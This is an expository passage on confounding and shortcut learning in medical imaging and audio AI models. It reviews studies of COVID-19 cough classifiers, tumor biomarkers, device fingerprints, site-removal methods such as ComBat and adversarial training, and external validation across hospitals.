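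Suppose that isolating one person does as much harm as 0.02 infections. The total harm from isolation is then equal to about 42 infections, and the program has a net benefit equal to preventing 88 infections. If isolating one person does as much harm as 0.2 infections, the total rises to 418 and the program does more harm than good. Coppock and colleagues made this kind of calculation with their models and found that whether adding audio to the questionnaire helped depended on how common the infection was and how much harm isolation did.

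They repeated the comparison on COVID-19 Sounds, a public dataset that another team had collected. On its test set of 200 people, the AUROC was 0.81 for a questionnaire on symptoms and personal details, 0.68 for their own type of audio model applied to coughs, and 0.66 for the other team's published model. In a version that resembled the general population, the questionnaire scored 0.79 and their audio model 0.68. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on the UK recordings. The sample was still biased, though, since 84% of the infected people in it had symptoms, compared with 49% of the others.

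### The signal that remained

After matching, the AUROC was 0.619 (95% confidence interval 0.594 to 0.644), so the model could still tell infected people from uninfected people with similar symptoms somewhat better than chance. It may have detected a faint sound of the infection itself, or some difference that matching had not removed.

One of Pigoli and colleagues' results makes leftover differences a strong candidate. They tested a simple audio model alongside a model that used only the information volunteers had given about themselves:

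| Test set | Simple audio model | Personal information only |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Designed to be hard | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Matched | 0.60 | 0.59 |

If matching had removed all the predictive signal in the personal information, the last figure would be close to 0.5. It was probably higher because the researchers had not matched on every symptom. Two people with a cough and a sore throat could be in the same stratum even if only one of them also had a fever and a lost sense of smell. They could also differ in age by up to ten years. An audio model that can roughly estimate how ill or how old someone is could use these differences to reach 0.60 without detecting anything specific to COVID-19.

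Other differences were not in the data. People in Test and Trace usually took a test a few days after noticing symptoms, while people in REACT-1 took one at a time unrelated to symptoms. The researchers also kept only recordings people made after their test result. Someone who has just learned that they are infected may cough or read aloud differently, and matching cannot correct for that.

The signal was weak but widespread. The confidence interval included 0.62 in 84 of the 88 largest strata. The result is therefore unlikely to have come from one unusual group of volunteers, but differences in how ill people were could occur in every stratum.

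Scores also depended on the kind of recording. In the matched test, the same type of model scored 0.619 on the sentence, 0.581 on breathing out, 0.577 on three coughs and 0.561 on a single cough. Most of the early claims were about coughs, which were among the least informative sounds.

Coppock and colleagues ran two further experiments to find the source of the signal, both detailed in the preprint of their study, *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (2022). In the first, they deliberately trained models too weak to distinguish coughing from laughing reliably. They reasoned that such a model could not detect anything as subtle as COVID-19, so anyone it classified correctly must have been recognizable by a confounder. When they removed those people from the matched test set, the main model's balanced accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.51, which is close to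 guessing.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks. If two models use any of the same information, removing the people one model classifies correctly will lower the other's score, whether that information is a confounder or a sign of disease. A weak model that can't tell a cough from a laugh might also still detect a simple sign of infection, such as a hoarse voice.

In the second experiment, Coppock and colleagues replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar recording from an uninfected person. The score of a model that depended on a sound unique to COVID-19 should then have dropped to 0.5. The simple audio model's score dropped from 0.60 to 0.55, which suggests that part of it came from sounds that uninfected people also make. They call the two experiments inconclusive. Differences in unmatched symptoms could plausibly explain the whole remaining signal, but nobody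 has shown that they do.

### Tumor biomarkers that occur together

Much of the link between symptoms and infection in the COVID-19 study came from recruitment, whereas much of the confounding in tumor biomarkers comes from biology and would be present even in a random sample of patients. Dawood and colleagues used stratification to measure the effect of this confounding.

They first used odds ratios to look for biomarkers that depend on each other. Suppose 60 of 100 tumors with mutation A also have mutation B, compared with 20 of 100 tumors without A. The odds of having B are 60/40 in the first group and 20/80 in the second, so the odds ratio is 1.5/0.25, or 6. A ratio of 1 means the mutations are independent, and a ratio below 1 means they tend to exclude each other. Mutations can occur together because one process, such as faulty DNA repair, produces both. They can exclude each other when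 either one is enough to make the tumor grow, so a second brings no advantage.

The researchers then trained models to predict one biomarker and tested them separately on tumors with and without a second, associated biomarker. They also stratified by tumor grade and by mutational burden, the number of mutations in the tumor. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026) reports a total of 8,221 patients and says the aim was to distinguish an ideal model, which responds only to a biomarker's own effects on tissue, from a confounded one. An ideal model should do about equally well in every stratum.

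Many models did not. Those that predicted estrogen receptor status in breast cancer, which helps determine whether hormone treatment will work, were much less accurate on tumors with a mutation in the gene *CDH1*. In their replies to the journal's reviewers, Dawood and colleagues also give results by tumor grade, several of which concern TP53, a gene that normally stops damaged cells from dividing. The table includes tumors from TCGA and from CPTAC, another public collection, which they used for external validation.

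| Biomarker and cancer | Source | Model | AUROC, all grades | AUROC, high grade only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP53, endometrial | TCGA | Predicts one biomarker | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| TP53, endometrial | TCGA | Predicts several at once | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| TP53, endometrial | CPTAC | Predicts one biomarker | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| TP53, endometrial | CPTAC | Predicts several at once | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Both models used features from TITAN, a large network pretrained on 330,000 slides. Predicting several biomarkers at once improved results on the outside collection, but the model still did worse among high-grade tumors.

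With one of the older models, the AUROC for high-grade endometrial tumors was 0.70 in TCGA and 0.36 in CPTAC. As in the test with hidden lungs, a score this far below 0.5 suggests that a cue had reversed its meaning. Dawood and colleagues point out that high-grade tumors had more TP53 mutations in TCGA but fewer in CPTAC. That could mislead a model across all grades, but it does not fully explain a failure among high-grade tumors alone. There, the model must have been responding to finer differences in appearance or to something else that varied between the collections. Chance may also have contributed if CPTAC had few high-grade tumors.

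### Objections from the reviewers

One reviewer argued that the drops might reflect differences between groups of patients rather than dependence on other biomarkers. Dawood and colleagues responded with more analyses of breast cancer. Age and sex differed little between patients with and without each biomarker, and race differed moderately at most, but grade differed more. They then trained separate models for each grade, and the AUROC for TP53 fell from 0.84 for all tumors to about 0.73 within grades. When they repeated the analysis on only the 717 White patients, the AUROC for estrogen receptor status was 0.85 overall and 0.66 among the lowest-grade tumors.

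These checks make age, sex and race unlikely explanations, but none holds the hospital constant. Hospitals leave recognizable signatures on TCGA slides, so some of the signal that remains within a grade could come from differences in staining or scanning.

The same reviewer wondered whether the models had too few examples of each combination of mutations. Dawood and colleagues agreed this was part of the problem, but said collecting enough examples would be impractical. Ten yes/no biomarkers have 1,024 possible combinations, or 3,072 when three grades are included. Even if the study's 8,221 patients all had the same cancer and were spread evenly, there would be fewer than three patients for each of the 3,072 combinations.

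Sample size also weakens one of their arguments. They say that if grade had inflated the overall scores, models trained on a single grade would score lower, as they did. But a model trained on one grade also has fewer tumors to learn from, which would lower its score even without confounding. Training on an equally small sample of mixed grades would show how much of the drop is due to grade. The endometrial results seem stronger on this point because the researchers report the same model's score on all tumors and then on only the high-grade ones.

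Another reviewer asked how accurate such a model would have to be before it changed a patient's care. Dawood and colleagues declined to name a single AUROC because the answer depends on how common the biomarker is and how much harm each error does. They said a model would need comparable accuracy in prospective studies at several sites, with stable results in every subgroup, to replace a molecular test. They concluded that neither the AI models nor tumor grade meets that standard.

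### Tumor grade as a baseline

Pathologists already record a grade for most tumors, so it can serve as a baseline without extra work. Kim Branson, one of Dawood's co-authors, argued that a model with no "information gain above a simple pathologist-assigned grade" has only automated a shortcut.

The University of Warwick reports scores of just over 80% for the AI systems and about 75% for grade alone. The gap is small, but it does not measure information gain, because two predictors with equal scores can be right about different patients, like the lung sign and the scanner in the two-hospital example. To measure what a slide model adds, researchers would have to combine it with grade and compare the result with grade alone, as Coppock and colleagues did with audio and the questionnaire. The gain might be larger or smaller than five points.

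A model can beat the baseline without detecting the target. For example, a model that recognized both the grade and the hospital could predict a mutation better than grade alone if the mutation were more common at some hospitals than at others. A simple baseline is most informative when the AI model adds nothing to it, because then there is little reason to use the model, whatever it has learned.

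### Removing part of the disease

Matching and stratification can also remove real signs of the target. If a mutation makes cells look abnormal, it also raises the tumor's grade, so comparing only tumors of the same grade hides much of the mutation's effect.

TP53 in endometrial cancer may be such a case. *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Pathology for Molecular Classification of Endometrial Cancer* notes that models often distinguish tumors with abnormal p53, the protein that TP53 encodes, better than other subtypes. The review suggests that the markedly abnormal nuclei of these tumors provide a relatively stable signal. A model that relies on those nuclei would do worse among tumors of a single grade, even if the TP53 mutation had caused the abnormality.

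A model that recognizes only grade would lose its advantage within each grade, whether the mutation causes the high grade or just accompanies it. A drop in performance within grades therefore shows that a model depends on something associated with grade, but deciding whether grade is a shortcut requires knowledge of the biology.

The same problem arises with COVID-19, since the virus causes coughs and sore throats. Coppock and colleagues matched on symptoms, which removed a true effect of the infection along with the false association from recruitment. They did this on purpose because they wanted to know whether a recording contains anything beyond the symptoms, which people can report themselves without an AI model.

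Coppock and colleagues mention other uses, such as passive monitoring and cases where people have a reason to give false answers, for which no reliable questionnaire exists. For these uses, the AUROC of about 0.73 in the simulated general population is more relevant than the 0.62 after matching, although the 0.73 may still partly reflect how participants were recruited.

A confounded model can be useful for the same reason, if the association it depends on holds where doctors use it. *The role of artificial intelligence-based foundation models and “copilots” in cancer pathology* describes a model that predicts mutations in EGFR, a gene used to guide lung cancer treatment. In a silent trial, where the model ran alongside normal care without affecting it, its AUROC was 0.890. The researchers estimated that it could reduce the number of rapid molecular tests by up to 43% without lowering diagnostic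 standards. These results support using the model for triage in similar patients, but they do not show whether it detects EGFR mutations themselves or features that usually accompany them.

### Too few comparable patients

Even a very large study can have few comparable people. Among the first 37,018 volunteers in the COVID-19 study, only 962 uninfected people joined through Test and Trace and 164 infected people through REACT-1. Matching on recruitment route alone could therefore produce at most 1,126 pairs. Coppock and colleagues also matched on age, gender and symptoms, which gave them 907 pairs from a test set of 11,121 people. The confidence interval was about three times as wide as on the random split.

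Matching on more variables makes the groups more alike but leaves fewer people in each. For the matched training set, Coppock and colleagues used a slightly different list of variables to keep more people, which left 2,599 pairs. A study with only a few hundred patients, which is common in this field, could hardly match on more than two or three variables.

Recruiting comparable people in the first place is more efficient. Pigoli and colleagues found that people with symptoms who tested negative through Test and Trace were much less likely to take part than those who tested positive. They recommend watching for such imbalances during recruitment and making an extra effort to enroll the underrepresented group. For tumor studies, Dawood and colleagues recommend including patients in whom the biomarker and the features that usually accompany it do not occur together, such as people with a BRAF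 mutation but no MSI. They also advise choosing the strata in advance and calculating the sample size for each one, not just for the whole study.

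## Experiments on device differences and on methods to remove them

In 2002, Petricoin and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that a pattern of blood proteins could reveal ovarian cancer. In their test set, the pattern correctly classified all 50 women with cancer and 63 of the 66 without it. Keith Baggerly, Jeffrey Morris and Kevin Coombes reanalyzed the team's public data and reported in 2004 that patterns from one dataset did not work in another. They could also separate cancer samples from the others using parts of the readout where the instrument records mostly noise, which suggested that the laboratory had processed the samples differently.

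Baggerly and colleagues had to infer the cause from data that had already been collected. Researchers can get firmer evidence by introducing the shortcut themselves, because they then know what it is and how strongly it correlates with the diagnosis.

### Two units of the same imaging device

Photoacoustic imaging sends short pulses of laser light into the body. Blood and other tissues absorb the light and give off ultrasound, which the device uses to map the blood and its oxygen content. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) analyzed calf images from 295 people, 153 of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. A German hospital had scanned them on two devices of the same commercial model.

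Each unit produced different artifacts in its images. Unit 1 had four broken sensors out of 256 and produced ring-shaped noise. On unit 2, 32 sensors responded slightly too early, which caused streaks, and the skin appeared about 1.6 mm deeper. The researchers corrected for all these differences and then trained a network to identify which unit had made an image.

The network had an AUROC of 1.0 on 64 people who were not in its training data. It still reached 0.98 when given only a 3 mm square of tissue, about 1% of the image, recorded at six wavelengths of light. With a single wavelength, the AUROC for the same square was 0.74. The remaining differences were therefore spread throughout the image, so cropping could not remove them.

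To find out whether a diagnostic model would use these differences, Bender and colleagues built training sets of 96 people. In each set, half the people had the disease and half came from each of the two units, but the number of patients from unit 2 varied between sets. They then calculated how well each model would perform on test sets with the same imbalance, no imbalance or the opposite imbalance.

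| Training patients from unit 2 | Healthy people from unit 2 | AUROC, same imbalance | AUROC, no imbalance | AUROC, opposite imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 48 | 24 of 48 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 30 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 36 of 48 | 12 of 48 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 42 of 48 | 6 of 48 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

As the imbalance grew, the models scored higher on test data with the same imbalance but became worse at detecting the disease. The model in the last row used only the device, and its AUROC matched the rule from the two-hospital example across all the test sets.

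The figures are imprecise because they all come from the same 64 people, reweighted to create each imbalance. For example, the 0.68 in the third row has a 95% confidence interval from 0.57 to 0.79. An imbalance in the other direction reduced performance less, with an AUROC of 0.75 on balanced data when 36 of the 48 patients were on unit 1. The figures fall from left to right in every unbalanced row, and this consistency is stronger evidence than any single figure.

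Although the two units were the same model, they were different hardware versions, with different probe membranes and laser shielding, so two units of the same version might be harder to tell apart. They had also scanned different people, and any difference between those groups could have helped the network distinguish the units.

Small studies can develop an imbalance by chance. If researchers randomly assign 15 patients and 15 healthy people to two devices, with 15 people on each, one device will scan at least ten of the patients about 14% of the time. That is a stronger link between device and diagnosis than in the second row of the table, where Bender and colleagues already saw bias.

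Using only one device does not fully solve the problem. Sensors degrade, membranes wear and manufacturers update their software, so the marks a device leaves on its images change over time. Bender and colleagues warn that these changes are especially risky when a study enrolls one group after the other. If a clinic scans all its patients in spring and all its healthy volunteers in fall, and a sensor fails in summer, the resulting streak will identify the healthy volunteers perfectly. A subject-wise split would not reveal this, because the streak appears in every volunteer's images, in both the training and test sets. Bender and colleagues did not test this scenario, but it follows from their main result. A clinic can avoid it by enrolling both groups over the same period.

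### How the removal methods work

Some methods try to make a device difference undetectable, while others make it useless as a predictor of the diagnosis.

Balancing the data makes the hospital useless for predicting illness. In the two-hospital example, researchers could discard 600 of the ill patients from hospital A and 600 of the patients without the illness from hospital B. This would leave 200 people in each of the four groups, but lose 1,200 of the 2,000 patients. Researchers could instead show the model the people in the smaller groups four times as often, or count errors on those people four times as heavily. Repeating people adds no new information. The data can't be balanced if a group is empty, as in the COVID-19 dataset that DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt.

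Harmonization adjusts the features, the numbers that describe each image, to try to make the difference undetectable. The best-known method is ComBat, which Johnson, Li and Rabinovic developed for gene activity data. ComBat estimates how much each site shifts and stretches each feature, then reverses both effects. This can go wrong when the disease is more common at one site.

Suppose two hospitals have identical scanners, and a feature equals 10 in ill patients and 0 in everyone else. If 80% of the patients at hospital A are ill and 20% at hospital B, the feature averages 8 at A and 2 at B. A simple correction that subtracts each hospital's average gives ill patients a value of 2 at A and 8 at B, so it creates a difference between ill patients at the two hospitals. Researchers can set ComBat to account for the diagnosis, but they won't know the diagnosis of the new patients they want to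 test.

Adversarial training removes site information while the model learns. An encoder turns the image into features, which a disease classifier uses to predict disease and a site classifier uses to predict the site. The site classifier learns to recognize the site, while the encoder learns features that make the disease classifier more accurate and the site classifier less accurate. The encoder minimizes L(disease) − λ × L(site), where each L is a classifier's loss and λ sets the weight given to removing site information.

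Feature separation keeps the nuisance information but confines it to one part of the representation. The network divides its features into two parts, one for predicting the disease and the other for predicting the confounder, and a training penalty discourages statistical dependence between them. One such penalty, distance correlation, measures whether patients who are far apart in one part also tend to be far apart in the other. Another uses an extra network to estimate the mutual information between the two parts, which is how much one reveals about the other. The model makes its diagnosis from the disease part alone.

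### Results with a known shortcut

Müller and Berens compared these approaches, apart from harmonization, in their February 2026 benchmark. For chest X-rays, they chose training images so that 95% showed either a man with pleural effusion or a woman without it. For retinal scans, the target was drusen, which are small deposits under the retina. They created the shortcut in these scans by filtering out a narrow band of fine detail to imitate a difference in image acquisition. They then tested the models on data with no link between the confounder and the disease, and on data with the link reversed.

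| Method | X-rays, no link | X-rays, link reversed | Retina, no link | Retina, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Separation by distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| The same, plus rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Separation by mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

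Müller and Berens conclude that the best models combine rebalancing with feature separation. The retinal results support this, but on X-rays the combination scored only 0.01 higher than rebalancing alone, well within the variation between training runs. Separation by mutual information needed no rebalancing, but training with it took 52 minutes on the X-rays, compared with two or three minutes for rebalancing, with or without distance correlation.

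The methods helped less when the confounding was weaker. On retinal scans, clear gains appeared only when the shortcut agreed with the diagnosis in about 90% or more of the training images. On X-rays, several methods helped at 70% to 85% agreement. The methods could therefore help a lot or hardly at all on a dataset like the two-hospital example, which has 80% agreement.

ComBat did worse in a similar experiment on tissue slides. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) used slides from two hospitals at a time and gradually strengthened the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training data. They always tested on data without the link. Most models became much less accurate as the link grew stronger. ComBat lowered a model's average accuracy over all strengths of the link in 34 of 48 comparisons.

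ComBat mostly helped on one dataset and mostly did harm on another, and a developer could not have predicted the harm from the first dataset. It improved the average in nine of 12 comparisons on slides of lymph nodes from people with breast cancer, by up to 7.8 percentage points. On slides for distinguishing two types of breast cancer, it lowered the average in 11 of 12, by up to 8.5 points. Carretero and colleagues suggest that ComBat sometimes removes information that the model needs.

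Adversarial training looks more successful in a study of the same two types of breast cancer. Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, used slides from four hospitals and added a small adversarial component to existing pathology networks. With features from UNI, a widely used pathology network, the AUROC for recognizing the hospital fell from 0.95 to 0.58, while the AUROC for the cancer type fell only from 0.98 to 0.96. Across 11 networks, the hospital AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.99 before the component was added and from 0.49 to 0.76 afterward. The cancer AUROC never fell by more than 0.02.

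This result shows that removing the hospital signal can reduce accuracy only slightly, but not that removing it makes a model more reliable. Zhang had balanced the cancer types and hospitals, so the hospital was probably never much of a shortcut. The same four hospitals supplied the training and test slides, of which there were only 80. A new classifier trained on the altered features might still recognize the hospital, even if the one the encoder was trained against could not, but the paper does not describe training one.

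### Scanners and hospitals the model has not seen

The main reason to remove site information is to make a model work at new sites. In *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026) tested whether removing it achieves this. They estimated the stage of liver fibrosis, or scarring, using MRI scans of 460 people from three scanners. The share of people with cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, ranged from 38% to 61% across the scanners. They trained models on data from two scanners and tested them on the third, leaving out each scanner in turn.

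The main measure was a version of AUROC for diseases with several stages. It gives the chance that, of two people examined with the same scanner, the one with more advanced fibrosis has the higher score, so recognizing the scanner doesn't improve the result.

An ordinary deep network scored 0.646, and with adversarial training it scored 0.640 (95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.034 to 0.023). Randomly varying the brightness, blur and noise of the training images to imitate different scanners gave 0.609. A simpler model using ComBat scored 0.643, but the researchers singled it out only after seeing the results. None of the methods clearly helped, although the confidence interval does not rule out a small benefit from adversarial training, which the researchers tested at only one strength.

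A classifier could identify the scanner from measurements of the liver's shape and texture almost perfectly, both before ComBat (AUROC 0.995) and after it (AUROC 0.999). ComBat corrects the average and spread of each feature separately, so a classifier can still use other differences between scanners, such as how features vary together.

Pritha and colleagues had also found a shortcut that they had introduced themselves. At first, a model using the shape and texture measurements detected cirrhosis on the third scanner with an AUROC of 0.726 when its training data included people from all three scanners. When they left that scanner out of the training data, the AUROC was 0.171, far worse than guessing.

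The cause was a software error that had cropped the liver out of 115 of the 460 scans and set most of their measurements to zero. Of the people affected, 74 of the 93 scanned on the first two scanners had cirrhosis, but none of the 22 scanned on the third did. A model trained on data from the first two scanners could learn that zeros meant cirrhosis, which was wrong on the third. After the researchers fixed the error, the two AUROCs were 0.568 and 0.519, so part of the original 0.726 had come from the error.

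They then planted similar errors by corrupting the measurements of 10% to 50% of the people from one scanner. In 24 versions of this experiment, the score changed by no more than 0.013 when all scanners contributed to the training data. When they left the corrupted scanner out of training, the score fell by up to 0.090. Ordinary cross-validation would therefore have missed errors that lowered the score on an unfamiliar scanner.

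In the liver study, the researchers had used all three scanners while developing their methods, especially the third, so no test was fully independent. ComBat also needed unlabeled scans from the new scanner, so a clinic would have to collect a batch before it could score its first patient.

The same team repeated the comparison on lymph node slides from four hospitals, this time standardizing each feature within each hospital. Afterwards, a simple classifier could no longer recognize the hospital at all, but tumor detection at new hospitals did not improve. The AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.929 and from 0.957 to 0.925 for two networks trained on pathology images, and stayed at about 0.87 for a general-purpose image network.

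A study of stomach tissue, *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026), also suggests that removing more site information does not necessarily help. Subtracting each hospital's average from the features reduced the accuracy of identifying the hospital from 91% to 71%. Always guessing the largest hospital would have given 52%. A more thorough correction reduced the accuracy to below 60% but brought no further gain in the main task. The hospital differences it removed seem to have been irrelevant to that task.

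Phuntsho and colleagues describe a lung cancer study by Vardi and colleagues (2026), who retrained a pathology network to make features from different hospitals more alike. Balanced accuracy at hospitals outside the training data rose from 81.6% to 83.8%. When the method also used unlabeled slides from the target hospital, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 84.9%. Phuntsho and colleagues warn against over-alignment, in which a method suppresses useful differences between patients along with differences between scanners.

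### When the disease and the shortcut overlap

Chest tubes illustrate the danger of removing too much. Doctors use them to treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) tested LEACE, which alters features so that no linear model (one that uses a weighted sum of the features) can detect a tube from them. In the test data, almost 90% of the images with a tube also showed a pneumothorax.

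The AUROC of a linear pneumothorax detector fell from 0.907 to 0.731 after the erasure. Some of this loss may be desirable, because the detector had probably been using the tubes. About 73% of the loss came from pairs of patients in which only one had a tube. The other 27% came from pairs with the same tube status, where recognizing a tube could not have helped, so the erasure also removed some real information about pneumothorax.

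After LEACE, simple models could no longer detect the tubes, but more flexible ones could. The AUROC of a small neural network, which is not limited to weighted sums, fell much less than theirs, from 0.918 to 0.897. Among patients with the same pneumothorax status, a classifier could still identify those with a tube, with an AUROC of 0.771.

### Fairness gains at new hospitals

Researchers use many of the same methods to stop models from using age, sex and race as shortcuts. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from one dataset. It measured unfairness mainly by comparing the share of ill patients that a model missed in each group. For an enlarged heart, this share differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Reweighting and adversarial training could close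 the gap with little loss in overall AUROC, as long as the test data came from the same source as the training data.

These gains did not reliably carry over to X-rays from other sources. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of a diagnostic task and a patient characteristic. In five, the models that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair on the new data. In three, fairness on the original data was only weakly related to fairness on the new data. The other eight showed a stronger positive relationship, so some gains did carry over, but a developer could not tell in advance which ones would.

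One of their examples shows how a gap between men and women can appear at a new hospital. A model for identifying normal X-rays wrongly cleared ill men and ill women at nearly the same rate on its original data. On data from elsewhere, this error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 points for women, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Equalizing the error rates on the original data could not have prevented this, since they were already nearly equal.

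Yang and colleagues also found that models whose features revealed less about patients' demographics were often the fairest on new data. The liver study offers only weak support for a similar rule about scanners. Across 13 sets of features, those that revealed less about the scanner tended to work slightly better on a new one, but this could easily be due to chance (correlation −0.37, p = 0.21). Thirteen sets are also too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The liver study measured accuracy, whereas Yang and colleagues measured fairness.

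### The limits of planted shortcuts

Planted shortcuts provide good evidence of cause and effect, but researchers choose the shortcuts' strength. Müller and Berens justified their 95% figure by pointing to the COVID-19 X-ray collections. These collections show that such strong confounding exists, but not how often it occurs. To find out, researchers would have to measure the link between site and diagnosis across many existing datasets, which is possible only where the site was recorded.

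A planted shortcut may also be easier to remove than a natural one. In the benchmark, the best method brought the AUROC on the reversed retinal data back to 0.98, close to the 0.99 that models achieved without the filter. On X-rays, where the patient's sex was a natural confounder, no method got above 0.85 on the reversed data. The two tasks differ in difficulty, so this comparison is only suggestive. But the retinal filter changed every affected image in the same way, whereas sex affects body shape, breast tissue and probably other features of an X-ray.

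All the methods in the benchmark also require researchers to know the confounder and its value for every training patient. When researchers tried to remove one cue from knee X-rays, their models switched to another, and Müller and Berens acknowledge that controlling one confounder does not rule out others. Bender and colleagues mention a method that needs no such information. It trains a model once, then trains it again with more weight on the cases the model got wrong, on the assumption that the shortcut failed in those cases. Some of those cases may instead have the wrong diagnosis on record, and the second round would then teach the model those errors.

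Like removal, testing works only for confounders that researchers know about, since they test a model by reversing the link between a confounder and the disease. A photoacoustic model could pass every test with the two units swapped and still rely on the date of the scan.

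## Testing at other hospitals and in routine use

Researchers have to identify a shortcut before they can reverse it, but they can test a model at another hospital without doing so. The scanners, staff, patients and routines there all differ at once, so researchers can't tell from a lower score which difference caused it. If the score doesn't change, both hospitals may have the same shortcut.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

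Zech and colleagues trained one network on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) hospital, one on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and one on both. They reserved a collection from Indiana for external testing. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | Both, pooled | Indiana |
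|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their pooled patients, but 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, about the same as the networks trained at a single hospital. The pooled score was higher because it also compared Mount Sinai patients with NIH patients. Ranking everyone by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the X-rays, gave 0.861. The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana is therefore misleading, since the network did at least as well there as it had within either of its own hospitals.

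To confirm that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC, both hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
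| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal score rose as the imbalance grew in either direction, which is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue. It is less certain that the imbalance reduced performance in Indiana, because only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays there had a pneumonia label and the 95% confidence intervals were therefore wide (0.552 to 0.730 in the first row and 0.645 to 0.819 in the balanced row).

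A network could still have identified the hospital if the metal tokens had been removed from the images. Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions. On average, a network could identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 regions per X-ray.

### COVID-19 models on outside X-rays

The COVID-19 models rebuilt by DeGrave and colleagues lost half their performance in Valencia, which could be due to shortcuts or to milder disease in the Valencia patients. The positive training images came largely from journal figures, which may show unusually clear cases. The Valencia diagnoses came from laboratory tests, so some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained. It also remained with simpler models. Milder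 disease is still not completely ruled out, because the signs a radiologist notes in routine work may be fainter than those in a journal figure.

The researchers also reversed the experiment by training on the Valencia data, where positive and negative X-rays came from the same region. The models again did well on internal test data and poorly on external data. Even this seemingly fairer dataset could contain shortcuts, because the negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two groups of images covered different periods.

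To test suspected cues, the researchers edited X-rays. Swapping the left/right markers between a positive and a negative image multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided the odds for the positive image by about 280. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative image, where they tended to be in the positive collection, multiplied the odds by about 700. These results are for individual images, so they show that the model could use the cues but not how much its overall score depended on them.

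The same limit applies to the conclusion that only a minority of the models' performance came from detecting COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues did not measure how much of the models' remaining score in Valencia came from cues that both datasets shared, such as sex and positioning.

Few developers of COVID-19 models had tested them on outside data. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) searched for papers on diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course from chest images. They kept 319 papers after screening the full texts, then excluded 258 in a quality review, mostly because of missing details or low quality scores. They judged none of the models in the remaining 61 fit for clinical use. The published version of the review covered 62 papers and came to the same conclusion, according to Healthcare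 in Europe's *Machine learning for Covid-19 diagnosis promising but still too flawed*.

Of the 61 papers, 47 reported only internal validation and 13 reported external validation. One of those 13 used an "external" collection that already contained its training data. Several papers used X-rays of children as the comparison group. Children were much less likely to have COVID-19, so, as Healthcare in Europe explains, a model could do well just by distinguishing children from adults. Only six of the 61 papers had a low risk of bias in how they selected patients, so the high scores reported across the papers gave little reason to think the models worked. Roberts and colleagues judged the quality of the evidence, however, and a badly documented model might still work.

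### How much scores usually fall

Most radiology algorithms do somewhat worse at other hospitals, though seldom as badly as the COVID-19 models. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 86 algorithms with published external tests. AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* reports that over 80% of them did worse on the external data, but only 24% did substantially worse.

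Those figures may be too favorable, because they exclude developers who never ran an external test or never published poor results from one. External data can also be too easy. Pearson's *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* describes a public collection of breast ultrasound images that contained very straightforward examples. A model can match or exceed its earlier score on such a collection and still fail on ordinary patients.

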